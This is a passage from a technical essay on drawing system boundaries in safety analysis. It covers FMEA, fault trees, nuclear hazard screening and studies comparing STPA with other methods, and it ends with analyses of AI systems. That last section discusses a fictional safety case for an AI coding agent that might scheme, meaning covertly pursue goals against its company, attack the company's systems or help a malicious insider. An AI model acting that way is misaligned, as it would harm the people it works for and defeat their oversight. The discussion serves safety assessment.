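An analysis can also leave out the effect of people doing exactly what they should. Vesely and colleagues describe a system with a probability of hardware failure of one in a million per month. Every month, the maintenance staff shut it down for a five-minute check. Five minutes is 1/12 of an hour, and a month has about 720 hours, so the probability that the system is unavailable at a given moment is roughly

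$$10^{-6}+\frac{1/12}{720}\approx10^{-6}+1.2\times10^{-4}.$$

The check makes the system unavailable more than 100 times as often as hardware failure does. An analyst who drew the boundary around the hardware would miss almost all of the unavailability and report it as one in a million.

The handbook remarks that the best maintenance policy here may be none at all, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the system is on standby, a failure stays hidden until somebody checks, and the monthly probability of failure is constant. Without any checks, the average unavailability over $N$ months is about $N/2\times10^{-6}$. This would take about 230 months, or 19 years, to reach the unavailability that the checks cause.

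But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the failure rate never changes. Parts wear out, and the monthly check may be why the rate is so low. It might be better to do the check when nobody needs the system, or to run a substitute during the check. The analyst can compare these options only if maintenance is inside the boundary.

### Screening external hazards at nuclear plants

Earthquakes, floods and other external hazards can damage many parts of a plant at once. Nuclear engineers usually include them in a probabilistic risk assessment, which models sequences of events that lead to an accident. The hazard comes first in the sequence, and fault trees help estimate the probability that the safety systems fail, given that the hazard has occurred.

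Modelling every conceivable hazard this way would take too much work, so analysts first screen out those that contribute very little to risk. In the United States, they follow a joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The edition announced in March 2024 covers internal and external hazards while a plant is at power (ANS, 2024).

Westinghouse (2026), a reactor manufacturer, gives two numerical criteria for older, Generation II plants. Analysts can screen out a hazard if it meets either of them:

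- It would cause damage to the reactor core less than once in a million years on average ($10^{-6}$ per year).
- It occurs less than once in 100,000 years on average ($10^{-5}$ per year), and the probability of core damage if it does occur is below 0.1.

The second criterion gives the same limit as the first, since $10^{-5}\times0.1=10^{-6}$. Its advantage is that the analyst needs only two rough upper bounds. Both are necessary because a rare hazard can still matter if it disables all the backups at once. For example, a flood that occurs once in 200,000 years and always damages the core would contribute $5\times10^{-6}$ per year, five times the limit.

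Screening each hazard separately doesn't limit their combined contribution. By the same reasoning as the bound for omitted events, 20 screened hazards could add up to almost $2\times10^{-5}$ per year. Most would probably be far below the limit, but an analyst who keeps a running total wouldn't have to assume this.

For newer, Generation III+ plants, the core damage criterion is 100 times stricter, at $10^{-8}$ per year. Westinghouse notes that this makes screening more challenging. A stricter limit makes sense if the modelled risk of these plants is lower, since a hazard that was negligible beside an older plant's other risks could dominate a newer plant's total. But no historical record is long enough to confirm a frequency of once in 100 million years, so the figure has to come from a model with its own boundary and assumptions.

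Westinghouse's example is solar flares, which can damage transformers and a plant's control electronics. The analysts divide flares into three groups by magnitude. This is sensible because weak and strong flares differ in frequency and effect, but whether the hazard meets the limit shouldn't depend on the grouping. If each group contributed $5\times10^{-7}$ per year, every group would meet the limit for an older plant on its own, but together they would exceed it by half.

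## Block diagrams, interfaces and conditions of use in FMEA

An FMEA starts from a list of parts, rather than from one top event as a fault tree does, so the analyst has to decide how finely to divide the system and how far to follow the effects of each failure.

### How far down and how far up

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) divides equipment into "indenture levels", with the whole system at the top and single parts at the bottom. The department cancelled the standard in 1998, but engineers still use much of its vocabulary. For each failure, the analyst records a local effect on the item itself, an effect on the next level up, and an end effect on the highest level. For example, if a fuel valve sticks shut, no fuel passes through it (local effect), the engine stops (next level), and the aircraft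 loses thrust (end effect).

The end effect depends on the highest level of the system that the analyst includes. A supplier who analyses only the engine would stop at "engine stops", and the aircraft's manufacturer would have to work out the effects on the aircraft. The choice of level also affects the severity rating, which runs from Category IV (unscheduled repair) to Category I (possible death or loss of the aircraft). Analysts who don't know the effects higher up rate the severity at their own level, so the rating may have to change once somebody analyses the larger system.

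Severity also helps determine how finely to divide the system. Under the standard's default guidelines, analysts go down to the lowest level at which an item has one of the two most serious ratings. For other items, they can stop at the level where maintenance staff make repairs. This puts the detail where failures matter most, but the ratings that determine the level of detail come from the analysis itself, so analysts have to start coarsely and add detail as the design develops.

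Analyses at different levels can be linked because a failure mode at one level is a cause of failure at the next level up. If a system contains a replaceable module, the Department of Defense requires a separate FMEA that treats the module as a system. The ways its outputs can fail then become the module's failure modes in the larger analysis. The European space standards body ECSS similarly describes how analysts use lower-level results to update the analysis of the whole system.

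### Ground rules

Before starting, the analyst writes down ground rules. Under the military standard, these cover the lowest level of the analysis, what counts as a failure, and whether to list hardware or functions. The analyst lists physical items in the hardware approach and what the items are supposed to do in the functional approach. The functional approach is more practical early in a design or when the system is very complex. ECSS allows only the functional approach for software and requires a separate analysis of how software reacts to hardware failures.

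Analysts can add ground rules later if requirements change, but they have to identify the additions separately. The final report must also list every item left out of the FMEA and give a reason for each.

Later guidance also puts these decisions first. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of the international standard IEC 60812, has the team identify boundaries and scenarios during planning, before dividing the item into elements. In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German car industry association VDA published a joint FMEA handbook with seven steps. In the first step, the team decides what the analysis will include and exclude.

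Some ground rules exclude causes implicitly. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's draft *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* assumes that all inputs to the system are within specification. An analyst studying a spacecraft's communications would therefore assume that signals from the Earth station are always within limits, and leave bad signals to whoever analyses the station. The Department of Defense is stricter and requires analysts to identify the failure modes of interfaces as well as items.

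### Two amplifiers and 28 unexamined failures

The two fault tree handbooks use a pair of amplifiers wired in parallel to show how an FMEA works. Each amplifier fails with probability $10^{-3}$. Of these failures, 90% are "open", which leaves the other amplifier working, and 5% are "short", which disables the whole system. The remaining 5% covers 28 other failure modes, such as a weak signal or an intermittent ground. Nobody has worked out their effects on the system, so Vesely and colleagues count them all as critical, meaning that any one would disable it.

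For each amplifier, the shorts contribute $5\times10^{-5}$ and the unexamined modes contribute the same. The calculated probability that a single failure disables the system is therefore

$$2\times(5\times10^{-5}+5\times10^{-5})=2\times10^{-4}.$$

Other assumptions give very different results for the same equipment:

| Which failures disable the system | Calculated probability |
|---|---|
| Any failure of either amplifier | $2\times10^{-3}$ |
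| A short or an unexamined failure of either amplifier | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Only a short of either amplifier | $1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Only the failure of both amplifiers, independently | $1\times10^{-6}$ |

The first row uses the "parts count" method, which needs no knowledge of failure modes but is very pessimistic for a system with backups. The third row gives the result if all 28 unexamined modes are harmless. The true contribution from single failures must lie between the second and third rows, so the unexamined modes can change the answer by at most a factor of two.

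This works because the analyst knows how often amplifiers fail in total. Even if nobody understands a particular failure mode, its probability is already included in the 5%. Causes outside the system boundary have no such total, so an analyst who has left out the power supply can't account for it by calling 5% of the amplifiers' failures "other".

Counting the unexamined modes as critical gives a cautious estimate, but the designers can't tell from it what to fix. Half of the $2\times10^{-4}$ comes from failures that may be harmless, so the next step should probably be to examine the most common of the 28.

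The Department of Defense has a formula that separates how often a failure occurs from how likely it is to cause harm. The criticality number of a failure mode is

$$C_m=\beta\,\alpha\,\lambda_p\,t,$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the part's failure rate, $t$ is its operating time, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of its failures that occur in this mode. The last factor, $\beta$, is the probability that the failure leads to the loss in question. It is 1 for a certain loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, and at most 0.1 for a possible one. Calling the 28 modes critical amounts to setting $\beta=1$ for each.

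Analysts choose $\beta$ by judgement, which can depend on conditions outside the system. For a fuel leak, $\beta$ depends on whether something nearby could ignite the fuel. An analyst who thinks ignition is unlikely can choose a low value, but under STPA's worst-case rule the analyst would count the leak's full consequences however unlikely ignition was.

### Boundary diagrams and interface matrices

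A block diagram shows a system's parts as boxes and the connections between them as lines. In a boundary diagram, the analyst also draws a line around the system under analysis and shows its neighbours outside. The military standard's example is an air compressor. Electric power comes in, a motor turns the compressor, and high-pressure air goes out. Sensors also report temperature and oil pressure so the machine can shut itself down.

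Engineers usually sort what crosses an interface into physical contact, energy, material and information. For the compressor, these could include the bolts that hold it to the floor, electricity, air and sensor readings. Sorting them this way makes omissions easier to notice, such as heat missing from the outputs of a diagram that shows electricity going in.

The Department of Defense defines interfaces as external systems that the equipment needs in order to work properly, such as those that supply power, cooling or input signals. This definition leaves out the equipment's effects on its neighbours. For example, a compressor can work properly while overheating the control cabinet beside it.

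An interface matrix helps with such cases. The analyst lists the parts and the neighbouring systems as both rows and columns, then records in each cell what passes between that pair. Some versions also score each interaction, from +2 if the system needs it to −2 if the designers must prevent it. Ten parts and five neighbouring systems give 45 pairs of parts and 50 pairs of a part and a neighbour. Checking these 95 pairs for four kinds of interaction takes 380 questions.

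Most of the answers will be "nothing", but the analyst has to consider pairs that the diagram doesn't connect. This partly makes up for a weakness of STPA's control structure, which doesn't normally show which parts are close together. The minesweeper's drain and the gyro-room door, for example, would have shared a cell in a matrix. But the matrix can't help if the drain isn't on the list, and the hull draftsmen might well have left it off as the plumbers' responsibility.

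### Disturbances and the parameter diagram

An interface matrix records what the parts and their neighbours exchange. A parameter diagram describes one function. The analyst lists the function's inputs, its intended output, the features that designers can adjust, and the ways the output can go wrong. The analyst also lists what could disturb the function, and engineers call these disturbances "noise factors".

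Noise factors usually fall into five groups. The table applies these groups to the rental cars that disabled themselves on a ferry. Every entry except the ferry is invented.

| Source of disturbance | Possible entry for the anti-theft device |
|---|---|
| Variation between units | One motion sensor is more sensitive than another |
| Wear and ageing | A corroded contact makes a running engine appear to be off |
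| Customer use | The driver takes the car on a ferry or has it towed |
| Surroundings | Waves move a parked car |
| Neighbouring systems | A low battery distorts the signal from the engine |

A hardware FMEA would probably not cover the ferry case, because no part of the car failed. In a functional FMEA, the team could list "disables the car when nobody is stealing it" as a failure of the device's function, with the ferry as a cause.

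The diagram's headings for customer use and surroundings could each prompt the team to think of the ferry, but a team that had never been to the coast might write only "hot weather" and "rough roads". Asking the rental company where its customers drive would probably help more than the diagram.

When equipment goes through several mission phases, the Department of Defense requires an environmental profile for each. A draft from NASA Goddard Space Flight Center gives a reason to do this. An FMEA typically assumes that an item was properly made and was working just before it failed. According to the draft, this assumption doesn't hold for spacecraft, so analysts have to consider faults from attaching the spacecraft to its launch vehicle, as well as the shock and vibration of launch.

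### Fault Hazard Analysis

Fault Hazard Analysis adds two columns to the FMEA table for causes that come from outside a component. Engineers developed it for projects with many organisations, one of which is responsible for putting the parts together. An early use was on the Minuteman III missile programme.

One extra column names any upstream component that could command or initiate the fault. The other lists the operating and environmental conditions the component is sensitive to, including the levels at which they could make it fail. The two columns correspond to the command and secondary faults of a fault tree.

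Relay K2 in the pressure tank example shows how the table might look:

| Column | Possible entry for relay K2 |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Contacts stay closed |
| Effect, up to the interface | Pump keeps running |
| Upstream components that could cause it | Pressure switch, timer |
| Conditions that could cause it | Heat or vibration above the relay's rated limits |

The analyst traces the effect only as far as a relevant interface, so the relay's supplier doesn't need to know what happens to the tank. The organisation that combines the analyses can then trace it beyond that interface. It can also compare the temperature limit in one supplier's table with the heat that another supplier's equipment gives off. Vesely and colleagues point out that the suppliers have to define faults in the same way for their analyses to be combined.

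By 2002, engineers generally no longer used Fault Hazard Analysis under that name, but Stamatelatos and colleagues report that some extended FMEAs include its ideas. The extra columns seem worth keeping even on a small project, because they require the analyst to consider each component's environment separately.

### People and the steps they carry out

Vesely and colleagues write that a circuit designer handles his electronic box with reverence, while the user drops it, kicks it and swears at it. A hardware FMEA can list a kick as a cause of failure, but most of what people do doesn't fit naturally into a table of parts.

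The military standard covers people's actions mainly after something has failed. The analyst records what would alert the operator and what the operator could do to limit the damage. The analyst should also consider any wrong action the operator would probably take in response to an abnormal indication. This covers a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine after a fire warning, but not one who shuts down an engine by mistake when nothing is wrong.

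A process FMEA covers more of these errors because its rows list steps instead of parts. BSI's examples include ordering a drug from a pharmacy and spraying paint in a factory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* suggests a similar form for reviewing an operation, with columns for the operation, the deviation, the consequence, and the action that would correct or reverse it.

In a use-related FMEA, which is common for medical devices, the steps are the tasks a person does when using a product. Suppose a nurse reads a prescription, enters the dose into an infusion pump, checks the display and presses start. The team would ask how each task could go wrong. The nurse might enter 50 instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is hard to see. Engineers call this a "use error" rather than a "user error", since the cause may be the design of the display. The team can rate the severity of the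 error without estimating its probability, which would require human reliability analysis.

The boundary of such an analysis is the list of tasks and users. If the list begins when the nurse picks up the pump, it leaves out the technician who set its clock and the cleaner who unplugged it overnight. If it includes only nurses, it leaves out a patient who presses a button to stop an alarm.

### The limits of a machine

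According to BSI, IEC 60812 covers processes that include human action but gives no specific guidance for safety applications. A team that uses FMEA for safety therefore has to look elsewhere for guidance on which people and conditions to consider. ISO 12100, the general safety standard for machinery, requires designers to determine a machine's limits before identifying its hazards.

| Limit | What the designer specifies |
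|---|---|
| Use | The machine's operating modes, who will use it, how well trained they are, and who else may be exposed |
| Space | How far the machine moves, how much room people need to operate and maintain it, and how it connects to its power supply |
| Time | How long the machine and its parts should last, and how often they need servicing |

Designers may also specify other limits, such as the materials the machine will process or the temperatures it will work in.

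The use limits include both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. People may react by reflex when a machine malfunctions, lose concentration, take the easiest way to do a job, or feel pressure to keep the machine running. Even if the manual has an instruction to switch off a jammed wood chipper before clearing the branch, a tired operator who is behind schedule may push the branch in with a foot. The designer can't put this misuse outside the boundary just by forbidding it in the manual.

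This boundary is wider than a strict reading of STPA's designer-control rule would give, because designers can't control whether a tired operator follows instructions. They can still change what happens when an operator ignores them, for example by making the feed chute too long for a foot to reach the blades.

It is hard to judge which misuse is foreseeable. Almost any misuse looks predictable after an accident, and a designer with little experience of building sites may fail to predict what workers there do every day. Accident reports and workplace visits make the judgement less dependent on the designer's imagination, but they help less with a new kind of machine, since nobody has misused it yet.

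### Failures in combination

The main objection to FMEA is that it examines failures one at a time. The Department of Defense tells analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, and the NASA Goddard draft makes the same assumption. But Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a combination of common, nearly harmless events is often more dangerous than a single rare one.

The restriction keeps the table short enough to fill in. A system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three.

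Analysts can still examine the combinations most likely to matter. Under the military standard, if nobody would notice a failure, the analyst has to look for a second failure that could combine with it to cause a catastrophic or critical condition. If an item is a backup, the analyst also has to consider the failures that would make the backup necessary. A relief valve that sticks shut does no harm until the pressure rises too high, so an analyst who considered the valve alone would rate the failure as harmless. The NASA Goddard Space Flight Center draft has a severity category, 1R, for failures of redundant items that could have catastrophic effects if all the items failed.

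For a small system, analysts can check every pair of failures with a double failure matrix. The handbooks' example is a motor that receives fuel through two parallel channels, each with a block valve followed by a control valve. If both valves in one channel stick open, nobody can shut off the fuel, which the handbooks rate as critical. If one valve in each channel sticks shut, the motor gets no fuel, which they rate as catastrophic. Two pairs of failures are critical and four are catastrophic. The handbooks give four and eight because they count each pair twice, once from each valve.

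Vesely and colleagues then connect the two channels with a pipe and another valve between the block valves and the control valves. Fuel can now get around a stuck valve, so the motor loses its supply only if both block valves or both control valves stick shut. This halves the number of catastrophic pairs. But the matrix covers only valves stuck open or shut, so it doesn't show that a leak in the new pipe could affect both channels.

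For larger systems, analysts usually remedy this by adding fault trees for the most serious outcomes. The FMEA supplies many of the basic events, and the fault tree's AND gates show which failures must occur together to cause the outcome. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts can't make a fault tree just by combining FMEAs. A list of what each failure does by itself doesn't show what two failures would do together, so analysts have to work backwards from the top event.

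The amplifier example shows why this is worth doing. Suppose engineers add a device that disconnects a faulty amplifier, so that no single failure can disable the system. The probability of system failure calculated in the FMEA falls from $2\times10^{-4}$ to zero, but the system still fails if both amplifiers do. The probability of that is $10^{-6}$ if they fail independently, and higher if a single cause can disable both. The FMEA can help find such causes if the analyst records what each part is sensitive to. An example report in BSI's standard lists parts with possible common cause failures. A fault tree analyst could use such a list to decide which parts not to treat as independent.

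## Whether different analysts and methods find the same hazards

Two engineers can follow the same guidance and draw different boundaries, or draw the same boundary and find different hazards inside it. It helps to measure these separately. Suppose a system can reach a loss by several routes. Let $b$ be the proportion of routes for which the analyst's boundary and list of inputs include everything needed to see the route. Let $d$ be the proportion of those routes that the analyst then finds. The proportion found overall is

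$$b\times d.$$

If $b$ is 0.7 and $d$ is 0.6, the analyst finds 42% of the routes. A better search technique could raise this to 70% at most, because the other 30% depend on something the analyst left out. An experiment that gives every participant the same system description largely fixes $b$, so it mainly tests $d$.

### Scores against a reference analysis

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) evaluated STPA and two other methods that look at whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. It measured whether people got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well their results matched a reference analysis. Consistency and agreement with the reference were weak to moderate for all three methods. People using STPA identified the most risks, but there were no statistically significant differences between the methods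 on either measure.

The study used signal detection theory, which sorts an analyst's answers into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Researchers often combine the four counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{HC-FM}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(C+F)(C+M)}},$$

where $H$ is the number of hits, $M$ misses, $F$ false alarms and $C$ correct rejections. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose the reference contains 20 of 100 candidate hazards, and an analyst picks 20, of which 12 are right. The score is 0.5. If the researchers add 900 irrelevant candidates and the analyst rejects them all, the score rises to 0.59, although the analyst hasn't found anything new.

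Researchers can count correct rejections only if they have a finite list of candidates, so someone has to decide beforehand what the analysis could contain. This makes the score a poor test of boundary choice. If the reference analysis of the rental cars had left out the ferry, an analyst who included it would have scored a false alarm.

McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* compared STPA and three other methods against a benchmark analysis of a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the highest Matthews coefficient and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But a different analyst used each method, so STPA may have done better because its analyst was the most skilled.

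Combining several people's analyses may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* found that individuals' Net-HARMS results matched an expert analysis poorly, but that pooling them improved the match significantly. Pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits, but this is usually acceptable in hazard analysis because a false alarm takes some time to review, while a missed hazard could kill someone. Pooling can't recover hazards that everyone missed, though, and people who all work from the same description are likely to miss whatever it omits.

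### Agreement about accidents

More evidence on agreement between analysts comes from accident analysis, which looks for the causes of a loss that has already happened. STPA's counterpart there is CAST, which also uses a control structure. AcciMap arranges causes in levels, from physical events up to government, and the newer AcciNet draws them as a network.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a study in which 30 practitioners used all three methods to analyse the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. The practitioners repeated their analyses four weeks later, and the researchers compared the analyses of ten of them with one another. The correlations were weak to moderate for every method, but analysts agreed with one another significantly more when using CAST than when using the other two.

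The researchers supplied the contributory factors to isolate the effect of the methods, so participants had to classify causes rather than find them or decide how far to look. For CAST, the researchers also supplied a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms. Part of CAST's advantage may also come from having fewer factors to classify, since participants had 17 to place with CAST and 37 with AcciMap. Even with this help, agreement was modest. People who had to draw the control structure themselves would probably agree less.

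The same paper reports two smaller studies. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes identified overlapped by 65% between analysts using CAST and by 38% between analysts using AcciMap. The overlap between methods was as low as 8%.

In the other study, Igene, Johnson and Long had three teams in healthcare use AcciMap, and the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. They agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about the organisations above them. Of these results, this is the closest to evidence about boundaries, because it suggests that agreement falls as analysts move outwards. It is consistent with the difficulty of deciding how far up the hierarchy an STPA diagram should go. But it comes from three teams who used AcciMap rather than STPA and knew that an accident had happened.

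### Students with three methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for the analysis. Each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

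| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant for every pair of methods. STPA also took significantly longer than either of the others.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the known correct answers that someone finds. They instead divided each method's count by the total from all three methods. The three shares add up to 100%, so they seem to have counted a requirement again each time another method produced it. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists and can't show how many requirements all three groups missed.

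The STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups, partly because they took 23% longer. Per minute, they reported about 10% more than the FMEA groups and about 45% more than the fault tree groups. But a fault tree covers only one top event, which puts it at a disadvantage when the task is to produce as many different requirements as possible.

The 21 students produced only nine common lists, three for each method, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. Within each system the shares add up to one, so a longer list for one method lowers the scores of the others. The significance test assumes independent results, so its p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

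Abdulkhaleq and Wagner gave the students design documents, a detailed description and a short video of each system, and these materials included the system's boundary. The description of the train door mentioned external sensors for the train's position and for emergencies, so the students didn't have to work out that the door's hazards depend on the train around it. Working that out is the difficult part of Leveson's door example.

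### Two analysts and one collision avoidance system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the earlier results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that both analyses had taken about the same time.

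STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The paper's text reports 13 hazards common to both, 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. But its detailed list matches only 11 of the STPA hazards to FMEA entries, leaving 11 that FMEA missed. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA entries. The paper's percentages for types of hazard also fit 11 better than 13 or 9.

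After merging those entries, the two methods found 30 distinct hazards, 11 of them in common. FMEA found half of the hazards on the STPA list. If it also found half of all discoverable hazards, its 19 merged entries imply a total of about 38, so both methods missed about eight. This is a rough estimate, and the true number missed is probably higher because some hazards are harder to find than others with any method.

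Neither analyst found a hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system doesn't involve much human input. But the system waits for the driver to respond to a warning, and the driver can override its braking. The paper's diagram shows the accelerator and the warning indicator but has no box for the driver. If the analysts took this diagram as their boundary, that may explain the lack of human-error hazards better than either method does.

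FMEA was sometimes the broader method. Its analyst listed an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device, and the STPA analyst did not. This difference may be due more to the analysts than to the methods, since the FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience and the STPA analyst had five years in research.

### Whether STPA finds more

Several published comparisons favour STPA more strongly. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues compared STPA with the two official analyses of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were in neither. Ishimatsu and colleagues found that STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus others involving software and system integration.

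Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who developed STPA, or helped to, had carried out the earlier comparisons. The additional requirements may still be right, and other engineers can check each one, but the comparisons don't show what the original teams would have found with the same time and brief. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment was more independent, though not completely. One of the three people who tested its design was a student developing software for STPA, and their suggestions shaped the training. The students in the main experiment didn't know the hypotheses.

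The result also depends on what researchers count as a hazard. One of the STPA hazards in the collision avoidance study is incorrect brake pressure caused by a missing vehicle status signal. Under Leveson and Thomas's criteria, this is a cause rather than a hazard. Many of the 22 entries would become causes of a single hazard, in which the car gets too close to something in front of it. An analyst who records every late or missing signal separately will have a longer list than one who groups them, even if the two lists would lead designers to the same safeguards.

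STPA seems to help people find more causes, particularly missing, wrong or late signals. Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA produced more detailed causes, which they attributed to its keywords, such as "not provided" and "provided too late". STPA can also include cases in which every part works, which a hardware FMEA normally excludes. This is an advantage, but it comes from a wider scope, and the Volpe team saw little of this advantage when it limited STPA to malfunctions.

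The evidence that STPA finds more system-level hazards is much weaker, and these comparisons barely test whether it leads to better system boundaries. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists the lack of evidence for reliability and validity as one of the long-standing problems with such methods.

### An experiment on boundary choice

None of these studies isolates the choice of boundary. To do that, researchers would have to withhold the tidy system description. They could instead give participants a file of drawings, manuals and notes on where customers will use the system, with the important facts scattered among irrelevant ones. The file on the rental cars might contain a circuit diagram of the anti-theft device and a list of rental offices, including one beside a ferry terminal.

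The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. One would get no guidance on boundaries, one would get STPA's designer-control rule, and one would get the headings of an ISO 26262 item definition. Before looking for hazards, each person would mark everything in the file as part of the system, as an outside influence to consider, or as irrelevant, and give a reason.

These answers would show how far participants agree, but all of them might leave out the ferry. The researchers would also need a set of known routes to a loss, preferably from accidents that happened after the documents in the file were written. An independent panel would decide in advance what a boundary must include for an analyst to find each route. The proportion of routes that an analyst could find within a participant's boundary would be a direct measure of $b$.

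In the second stage, participants would exchange boundaries. Several people would analyse the system using each boundary, with the same method and time limit. If the results vary more between boundaries than between analysts, the boundary matters more than the analyst's skill at searching. The time limit is essential because otherwise a participant could get a perfect $b$ by including everything. Under the limit, a wider boundary leaves less time for each part, so $d$ may fall.

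The experiment would have to be fairly large. If guidance raised $b$ from 0.6 to 0.7, researchers would need about 350 scored routes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten routes per person, each group would need at least 35 people, and probably more, because one person's ten results are not independent.

Past accidents show only the routes that have already led to a loss, and participants may recognise a well-known case. Recognition would be a worse problem for a language model that drafts hazard analyses, since its training data may include the accident report. A fair test of such a model would need unpublished incidents.

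## Where published analyses of AI systems put the boundary

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have applied these methods to AI systems. Their boundaries range from one customer's use of an AI tool to the entire company that develops the AI, and each boundary excludes different losses. Some wrote safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

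### The model and the system around it

An analyst could draw the boundary around the AI model alone. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of an architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that an AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. They wanted a clearer line because laws such as the EU's AI Act give model providers and system providers different duties. They surveyed existing definitions and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model" and related terms, often with no clear boundary between the two.

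ISO 26262 similarly treats a control unit without a sensor or actuator as an element rather than an item. A model by itself is a file of numbers, and it can't hurt anyone until software runs it and uses the output. An analysis of the model alone can cover what it tends to produce, but not where its output goes.

Two of the legal cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why both parts matter. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added had elicited the material. An analysis of the model alone would have missed those components. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but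 these didn't change the model, which may already have had the data embedded in it.

A system includes its model by definition, so a boundary around the system would cover the causes in both cases. But a company that builds a system on somebody else's model usually can't retrain that model.

### A coding agent at a fictional robot company

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for a company in that position. RobotCorp is an invented company whose robots share workspaces with people. It wants an AI coding agent, which uses Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model, to write code for its products. The system boundary includes:

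- the model as RobotCorp has configured it, with its permissions and the software that connects it to tools
- the checks on the code it writes
- changes to the robots that limit the harm from bad code
- monitoring for attacks by the agent on the company's other systems

The safety case also lists what it relies on but doesn't assure: the model as supplied, the internet and wider network, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the legal and regulatory environment, and the person who makes the decision. A reviewer can use this list to ask what happens if any entry changes. Under the safety case, if RobotCorp moves to a new version of the model, the agent can only propose code until the company has validated the new configuration.

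The case defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Read literally, this leaves out an accident that injures one person without killing them. The main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000, and the authors divide this figure by cause:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{20{,}000}}_{\text{human malice}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{mistakes}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{scheming}}$$

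The safety case addresses only scheming, in which the agent intentionally and covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's. It leaves malice and mistakes to other safety cases, so it covers only a quarter of the probability in its main claim. This boundary is acceptable if somebody writes the other cases.

Scheming could cause harm through the product code or through the agent's actions on RobotCorp's systems. The draft allocates the full scheming limit of 1 in 40,000 to the product code and gives no figure for RobotCorp's systems. If those systems were allowed the same amount, the total for scheming would be twice its limit. Barrett and colleagues describe the case as a work in progress and say they haven't yet set this allocation.

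Adding the figures works only if every way of causing harm belongs to exactly one branch. The authors assign cases with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, but they haven't tested this rule on such cases. When they compared their draft with official British guidance on human insiders, they noticed that the draft left out an AI that helps a malicious person get access to the company's data. This case involves both the agent and human malice, so the team responsible for each branch could leave it to the other, as the minesweeper's draftsmen did with the gyro room.

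The authors couldn't make a convincing case for the deployment as they first framed it. They then widened the system boundary to include the software development process, the way the company learns from experience, and the robots' wider environment. This gave them more places to put safeguards, such as physical limits on the robots that the agent's code can't override. Like the relief valve on the pressure tank, these limits would help no matter what was wrong with the code.

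However, they also changed the decision. The case now supports funding further work on the controls, which requires much less evidence than deploying the agent. The wider boundary therefore only partly explains why the case improved, and most of the evidence for the new controls doesn't exist yet. One of the authors' prompts for reviewers checks for the opposite temptation: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?"

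### When the model comes from another company

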